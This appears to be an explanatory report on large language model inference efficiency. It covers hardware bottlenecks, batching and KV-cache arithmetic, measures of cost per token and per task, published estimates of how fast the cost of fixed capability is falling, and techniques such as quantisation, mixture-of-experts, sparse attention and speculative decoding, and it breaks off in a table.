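# Will AI-driven gains in compute and token efficiency continue, or reach a hard limit?

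## What does it take to produce an AI answer, and what would count as a breakthrough or a limit?

Inference efficiency is how much useful output an AI system produces for a given amount of computing, energy or money. The term is mostly used for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer pays to train a model once, but inference, or running the trained model, costs money every time someone uses it. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, and since 2026 AI models have done part of the engineering behind the fall. Over the same period, people have begun to use these systems much more, and for longer jobs. Whether the gains can continue depends on how a model produces text and on which kind of cost one measures.

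Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. A model is a huge set of numbers called parameters, or weights. To produce a token, a chip does arithmetic with these numbers, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition.

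### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

Different parts of the hardware limit the two phases. A chip keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, stacked memory beside the processor, and has to fetch them before it can calculate anything. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, it fetches all the weights again for each token it writes, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Chip design has made this imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips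 rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 17-fold.

During decode, the chip also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two sets of numbers it holds) so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. It rereads the cache each time it writes a new token. The cache grows with both the input and the output. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports that it takes about 500 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. A long input therefore needs tens of gigabytes.

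The main remedy for idle arithmetic units is batching. If 64 people are waiting for answers, the chip can read the weights once and use them to write one token for each person. The KV cache can't be shared this way because every request has its own. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) identifies these caches as the limit on batching's benefit, because they fill the memory and add to what the chip must read at each step.

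### A worked example

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can read them all in 12.5 milliseconds, ignoring the KV cache for now, so it can run 80 steps a second. A single user therefore gets 80 tokens a second. With a batch of 64 users, each step produces 64 tokens, for a total of 5,120 a second, and each user still gets 80.

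This has a limit because each added user adds arithmetic, while the weight reading stays the same. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token needs 200 billion FLOP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that work out at 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 10 quadrillion FLOP a second on four-bit numbers for each chip. At an assumed half that arithmetic speed, 5 quadrillion FLOP a second, for the example's one-byte numbers, a chip can do the arithmetic for at most 25,000 tokens a second. It reaches that ceiling at a batch of about 312 (25,000 divided by 80). The last column below assumes that the chip rents for $4 an hour.

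| Users in the batch | Time to read weights | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0.04 ms | 80 | 80 | $13.89 |
| 64 | 12.5 ms | 2.6 ms | 80 | 5,120 | $0.22 |
| 312 | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 80 | about 25,000 | $0.04 |
| 625 | 12.5 ms | 25 ms | 40 | 25,000 | $0.04 |

Increasing the batch size past the crossover slows every user's response without lowering the cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the crossover as b\* = pC/2B, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's FLOP per second and B its memory bandwidth. The crossover doesn't depend on the model's size, and it barely depends on precision, because storing the weights in four bits instead of eight halves p but lets the chip calculate about twice as fast. Lower precision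 does speed up responses, since half the bytes take half the time to read.

Once the KV cache is included again, long contexts sharply reduce the number of tokens a chip can produce. Mistral Large 2, a dense model of 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token according to Erdil, or 36 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. If the model in the example needed the same, a GB200 chip, which has about 186 gigabytes of memory, would have room for only two such users after loading the weights. Each step would read 172 gigabytes instead of 100, and the chip would produce about 93 tokens a second in total, against 5,120 for the batch of 64 with short prompts. On the older H100 chip at $2 an hour, Erdil calculates that reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million output tokens at that context length, and a larger batch doesn't lower that cost.

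Erdil's full model also includes the time chips spend exchanging data when several share one AI model. That traffic grows with the batch, so a provider that wants fast answers often does best with a batch below the crossover. For short prompts, the delay in passing messages between chips matters more than memory speed, so doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less.

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a small share of the parameters. This cuts the arithmetic, but the chips must still read nearly all the weights from memory to serve a large batch. Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. On a 72-chip rack, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, arithmetic replaces memory reads as the bottleneck at about 870 simultaneous users. That is only a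 dozen per chip, because the same chips also have to do the prefill. With 25,000 tokens in, the threshold falls to about 130 users.

Real systems fall short of all these figures. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. At 30% of rated bandwidth, the lone user in the example would get 24 tokens a second instead of 80. Batching also saves less in practice than in theory. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold, compared with sixfold for perfect sharing.

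### Which cost?

Providers charge different prices per token for different types of token. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Rereading cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens. Output costs more than input because prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and decode doesn't. Erdil estimated that input should cost about a third as much as output. A "fast mode" for the same model generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price.

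Tokens are useful only for the tasks they help complete. Tokens per task is the number of tokens a model uses in one attempt at a task. Cost per completed task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for a single problem as the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $2 on average.

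Two further measures track costs over time. Cost at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a chosen level of performance. Frontier cost is the price of running the most capable model available at the time. The two can move in opposite directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from more expensive models.

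Energy per token is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on price. If the chip in the worked example drew a steady 1,000 watts, each token would take 12.5 joules for the lone user and about 0.2 joules in the batch of 64.

The invented numbers below show how much the measures can diverge in a year. Between the first column and the second, developers release a better model that thinks for longer and a small, cheap model that matches last year's best.

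| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, best model | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Frontier cost, per attempt | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task, best model | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost at fixed capability (50% success), per completed task | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Energy per token | 1 joule | 0.4 joules |
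| Energy per attempt | 100 kilojoules | 160 kilojoules |

Someone could take from this table that AI became 80% cheaper, or 50% cheaper, or 25% more expensive, and be right each time.

In practice, too, a model that is cheaper per token can cost more per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 for ordinary input and output. But on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project, Franzen reports that Opus averaged $12.82 a task at its highest effort setting, while Fable reached a nearly identical score for $6.72 at a lower one. Opus must have used between two and four times as many tokens, depending on how much of its input came from the cache. The cheapest model also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, cost about 400 times as much per correct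 two-digit addition as the small Llama 3.1 8B. On problems from a hard mathematics contest, with a paid human expert as the fallback, the expected cost of a solution was $2.85 with o1 available and $15.33 with the small Llama.

### Time horizon

Comparing costs at equal ability requires a measure of ability. A common one for agents, which are models that work through many steps and call tools until a task is done, is the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and then runs the agent on the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve for the agent's chance of success against human time and finds where the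 curve crosses 50%. The chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as t increases.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from under two hours to over twenty. Newer models are even harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Nor does the same proportional increase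 in horizon always represent the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the expected cost of a success for one problem with independent attempts, but it can mislead when the success rate is an average over many problems. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, where its average success rate is about 50%, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the mixed group.

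### What would count as a breakthrough

A breakthrough can mean a single jump well above the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden technological jumps, measures each jump by how many years ahead of trend it was and classes 10 to 100 years as moderate. That scale suits slow technologies. If the cost of a fixed AI capability were falling fourfold a year, a ten-year jump would cut it about a millionfold. A threshold of two years, meaning a sudden sixteenfold drop on top of the trend, seems more useful for AI. The drop would also have to come from the technology, because a provider can lower its prices without any gain in efficiency by accepting a thinner margin.

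The other meaning is that gains speed up because AI makes them. In that case there may be no single jump, and the evidence would be a shrinking halving time. If costs halve every six months and then every three, the pace has doubled, which is important but could be a one-off. A further drop to six weeks would suggest that each gain is helping to produce the next. Either pattern could also come from more staff, more chips or more money, so a fair test has to separate their effects from AI's. METR tried something similar at Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explaining most of the increase. That result is about capability, and the cost of inference needn't improve at the same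 rate.

### What would count as a limit

A physical bound is the strictest kind of limit because no engineering can overcome it. One example is the minimum energy it takes to move data. A limit on one design is easy to mistake for a physical bound. In the worked example, the model can't run faster than 80 steps a second on that chip, but four-bit weights would double that limit, and a smaller model or faster memory would raise it further. Showing that a physical bound matters requires showing how far today's machines are from it and that there is no other way to produce the same answer.

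A shortage can slow growth for years even when no hard limit is near. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for token demand grow about tenfold. If that gap persists, large models will become more expensive to use or providers will ration them, even as each chip does more work per joule. The signs of a shortage are that prices or waiting times rise while technical efficiency keeps improving, and that growth recovers once new factories and power stations open.

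AI use also reaches a limit when more of it isn't worth the price. Erol and colleagues suggest one benchmark, the cost of hiring a human expert to do the same job. The limit can also arrive within a single task. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 averaged $44.70 a task on FrontierCode and scored lower than it did on a cheaper setting. Usually, extra effort does improve the results, but not by enough to justify the price. Suppose a finished task is worth $20 and a longer run raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%. The extra five percentage points are worth $1, so a run that adds $2 to the bill loses money. If token prices fell by more than half, the same run would pay for itself.

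## How fast is the cost of a given level of AI performance falling?

The cost of reaching a fixed score on an AI benchmark has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year in recent years, according to the studies that measure the cost of running the whole test. Other kinds of estimate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Some track the price per token rather than per answer, and some average over every model on sale rather than using the cheapest one that reaches the score.

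List prices are the crudest measure. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in 2020 with the $1 per million input tokens it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model of July 2026. That is a 60-fold drop, or about twofold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price across the market fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about fourfold a year. Neither comparison holds ability constant, because Luna can do far more than GPT-3 could and the median depends on how many small models are on sale.

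### From the price of a token to the price of an answer

Researchers usually choose a benchmark score as a fixed level of capability and track the price of reaching it. In March 2025 Epoch AI did this with six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. It used older models' scores as thresholds, recorded each cheaper model that matched them, and fitted a trend line to the prices. Annual price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

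Reaching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, could do it for $0.12. Epoch AI puts the price decline for this threshold at 40-fold a year, based on the slope of a fitted line. The first and last prices alone give a decline of about 27-fold a year.

The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. The annual rate is an extrapolation from seven months and only four models. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were all recent and might not persist.

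A bigger problem is that these are prices per token, which miss the cost of the long workings that reasoning models write out before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

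log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c gives the change in cost at a constant score. Cost fell by an estimated 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9) on problems modelled on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with no fall at all.

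These rates describe models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold. They also found that the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant. On the other two benchmarks, spending made much less difference.

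The total cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2, on a low effort setting, needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell more than eightfold, but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, though Epoch AI's rough estimate of the general trend at the time was similar, at 5- to 10-fold a year.

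Other estimates, of 16- to 60-fold a year, describe how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell between 2023 and 2025. A model that takes less computing to train isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much computing to train as Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens.

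### New levels of ability get cheaper fastest

The most recent large estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score is falling comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

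The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first, the cost falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

This helps explain the wide ranges in the other studies. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which even early models could reach. An average over many thresholds therefore depends on how many of them models have reached only recently.

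Striking examples tend to overstate the trend. Roodman and Bye calculate that a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or around 90-fold a year, which is about seven times the average rate they report.

### The cheapest model and the whole market

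Two economic studies from late 2026 found much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI services of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability. The index comes from a regression:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

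The change in δ from month to month is the change in price at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 natural log units a year, so the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price of inference fell by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold, from February 2024 to October 2026. The paper used sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models by changing a line of code.

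Both studies found that almost none of the decline came from price cuts on existing models. Zhu tracked each model's own price and found that it fell only 7% a year. The savings come from new models that offer more for a similar price, so a customer who stays with an old model mostly misses them. Customers on OpenRouter rarely stay, and Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period.

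| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, six benchmarks | Up to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test at a fixed score, best-value models | about 5- to 12-fold |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | A whole test at a fixed score, two models | about 5-fold |
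| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Tokens on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens at list price, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between the last row and the others. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI did. That price fell just 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025, and 2.3-fold for the 75th percentile. But 14 models had already passed the median level when the period began, so the steepest fall in price at that level was probably over. Zhu's index is also based on token prices, so it would miss any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

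The 5- to 13-fold range is the better guide for someone choosing a model for a well-defined job, because they can pick the cheapest one that does it adequately. An economist who wants to know how much more AI the world gets for its spending needs something closer to Zhu's index, since many customers don't use the cheapest adequate model.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate the fall?

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. A cheap new model can match an expensive old one on a test and still be worse at other things. Developers often train small models to imitate a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

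A cheaper model can match an earlier one on some tasks but not on others. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship model OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that test professional and agentic work. But on a test of recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, so Luna wouldn't be an equivalent product for a law firm searching thousands of pages of contracts.

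Newer models may also have been trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link the capability scale over time. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for newer models than for older ones, in a way consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that included no fall. With a different correction for errors in the capability scores, removing them cut the estimate from 53% to 30%.

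These results are for Zhu's index, and the same correction might not apply to the 13-fold estimate. But they show that a few suspect benchmarks can account for much of an apparent price fall, even when everyone agrees on which models are best. Epoch AI has similarly criticized its own 2025 study, which it considers unusually vulnerable to contamination.

Benchmarks also leave out costs that AI doesn't reduce. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes retries, checking and a person who approves the result. Suppose a task needs $1 of inference and $5 of human review. A 13-fold fall in the cost of inference would reduce the total by about 15%, from $6 to $5.08.

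### Prices and the cost of serving a model

Price falls that come from thinner profit margins can't continue forever. In an earlier analysis of prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued that competition probably caused much of the steepest declines, those of 100-fold a year or more. To estimate the part that came from technical progress, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its lowest price should be close to the cost of the chips that run it. Prices for these models fell about 3- to 12-fold a year, depending on the method.

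*The Price of Progress* applies the same idea to whole benchmark runs. It then removes the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that a given amount of chip performance gets 30% cheaper each year.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
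| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The often-quoted figure of threefold a year from algorithms comes from the last row. "Algorithms" here means every technical improvement except better chips, including smaller models and more efficient software. The difference between the first two rows gives an estimate for the effect of competition, about 1.2-fold a year on the science questions and 2.5-fold on mathematics. Both estimates are rough. The calculation assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical pace, so if closed developers have better methods, part of the difference is due to technology rather than competition. The confidence interval for open-weight models on mathematics is also wide, from 1.9 to 11.3.

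The hardware adjustment is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, close to the 43% implied by the 30% fall in cost. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Raw performance may understate how much better chips have become at inference, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a similar gap existed in 2024 and 2025, some of the threefold gain credited to algorithms came from hardware.

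Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that the company had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% during 2025, or about 4.5-fold. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2025 that software improvements alone let the company produce 90% more tokens on the same chip than a year before. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, 33 times less than a year earlier.

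These companies measured different things. Microsoft's figure excludes gains from better chips. Google's covers whatever prompts users sent and whichever models answered them, so moving users to a more efficient model counts as a gain. None of the figures holds model ability constant, and the companies chose what to disclose. Still, the figures are evidence that the cost of serving models has fallen severalfold and that lower margins don't fully explain the fall in prices.

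AI companies are losing money and may be selling below cost, so prices may overstate how fast costs are falling. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article raised this, and expected the curve to be much flatter if it included the losses. Subsidies exaggerate the fall only if they grow, and even then they can explain only part of it. If providers charged twice their costs at first and half their costs two years later, that alone would reduce prices fourfold. A 13-fold annual fall compounds to 169-fold over two years, so costs would still have fallen 42-fold, or 6.5-fold a year.

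### Has the trend held in 2026?

Zhu's index rose by an estimated 5% between January and July 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The whole decline happened in 2025, half of it in February and September, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

Because prices fall in such large steps, a flat half-year is weak evidence of a slowdown. The data also stop before Zhu's index could include GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out in July, because new models become eligible a month after launch. Including August steepens the average fall from 40% to 52% a year, but Zhu switched to a different source of prices that month and doesn't trust the change.

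The cost of an answer can also fall when token prices don't. In the FrontierMath comparison, the price per token rose almost threefold while the total cost fell threefold. A token price index would have shown AI becoming more expensive. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a decline. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to all earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. That is too few to confirm or refute the 13-fold estimate.

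Studies that count tokens per task give a more encouraging picture of 2026. Roodman and Bye's data include Luna, and their 13-fold average is above the 5- to 10-fold that Epoch AI suggested in February, though they don't give a separate rate for this year. An August blog post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and finds that the decline is accelerating. It uses measured costs per task from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but a single company's blog post deserves less weight than the larger studies.

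The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score probably kept falling at least fivefold a year into the summer of 2026. There is no good evidence yet on whether the rate has changed since then.

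## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and can they be repeated?

Technical improvements other than better chips have cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by a factor of about three each year. Developers store model weights in fewer bits, use only part of a model for each token, keep less of the context in memory, draft several tokens at once, train small models on the output of stronger ones (distillation), and train models to reason more briefly. Developers have already achieved most of the possible gain from several of these techniques. Distillation can keep producing gains for longer, but only while the best models keep improving.

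### Lower-precision numbers

Quantisation means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its KV cache, with fewer bits per number. Developers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and are now moving to 4. Each step halves the memory needed and can make a model run about twice as fast.

A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so a single scale for the whole model would round many small weights to zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 format puts the numbers in groups of 16 and stores an eight-bit scaling factor for each group. That adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses 44% less memory than plain eight-bit numbers.

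So far, training in four bits has reduced quality only slightly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model, one trained in four bits (NVFP4) and one in eight, each on 10 trillion tokens. They performed about equally well on most benchmarks, though the four-bit version was slightly worse at coding, which may have been noise. There is less evidence for the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several four-bit methods on medium-sized models, and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for bigger runs or for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an agent.

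Some efficiency gains also have to wait for new chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that most of the models' weights use four bits, while the numbers those weights are multiplied by use eight. Current chips do this mixed calculation no faster than one that uses eight bits throughout. DeepSeek already saves memory this way, but making the arithmetic about a third more efficient requires new hardware.

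Precision can be halved only twice more, from four bits per parameter to one, and the second halving may save little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model stores 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A one-bit parameter can't hold that much, so a one-bit model would need more parameters to store the same facts, which would cancel part of the saving.

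### Using part of the model

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model of that name with 384 of these experts in each layer. Each token uses six of them, plus one additional expert that every token uses. For each token it writes, the model uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters, or about 3%.

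That doesn't make it 34 times as efficient, because a dense model with 552 billion parameters would probably be more capable. Comparing models of similar ability is fairer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Compressed attention and lower precision also contributed to this elevenfold difference.

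In theory, using a smaller share of the model is always better. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) tested shares from 100% down to 0.8% and found that smaller shares consistently gave better models for the same training compute. The advantage grew with the training budget.

Real hardware sets a limit sooner, because the chips must store all the experts and send tokens between them. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) calculated the best design for four servers running for five days. When they counted only arithmetic, the best model left 98.5% of its parameters inactive for each token. But above 96%, the servers ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training in time, and the best achievable model was less sparse. The threshold will differ on other clusters, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already leaves 97% of its parameters inactive. Going from 3% active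 to 1.5% would at most halve the arithmetic, and it wouldn't reduce the memory needed for the weights.

### Keeping less of the context

With ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. Sparse attention adds a low-compute scoring step that selects the most relevant entries in the KV cache, and the model attends only to those. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selects 512 entries and also attends to the 128 most recent tokens.

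DeepSeek also shrank the cache. Only four of the model's 40 layers create long-term cache entries, and the others reuse them or look only at recent tokens. In three of those four layers, each entry covers two tokens, so the model stores an average of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the scoring step. At slightly over four bits per number, an entry takes 356 bytes, so the long-term cache takes 890 bytes per token.

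DeepSeek says its model needs 437 times less memory to store context than its first model did. A context of 100,000 tokens takes 89 megabytes, while the older Mistral Large 2 needs 36 gigabytes, about 400 times as much. DeepSeek's model also skips the upper half of its layers for most of the prompt, which nearly halves the compute needed for prefill.

Much of the possible saving in arithmetic has already been achieved. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each output token rises by only a quarter, so eliminating that increase would save only a fifth of the arithmetic per token at a million tokens. Smaller caches would still free up memory, but at some risk to quality. DeepSeek warns that the scoring step could pick the wrong entries in untested situations.

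### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chip reads the large model's weights once in either case.

The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability divided by the draft model's. If the large model gives a token 30% and the draft model gives it 60%, the large model accepts it half the time. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using probabilities adjusted for the draft model's errors. The method, introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers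 via Speculative Decoding* (2022), is designed so that the output follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself.

Suppose the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others. It keeps at least one drafted token with probability a, at least two with probability a², and all k with probability a^k. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of drafted tokens it keeps. Each pass also produces one token from the large model itself, either the replacement or an extra token after a fully accepted draft. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

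E = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a)

The last step works because multiplying the sum by (1 − a) cancels every term except 1 and −a^(k+1).

With a = 0.8 and k = 5, E is (1 − 0.262)/0.2, or 3.69 tokens per pass. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the speed-up is 3.69/1.25, or about 2.95-fold. The large model also does 63% more arithmetic per token than in ordinary decoding, because it processes six positions to produce 3.69 tokens.

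| Chance of accepting each token | Tokens per pass, 2 drafted | 5 drafted | No limit on draft length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
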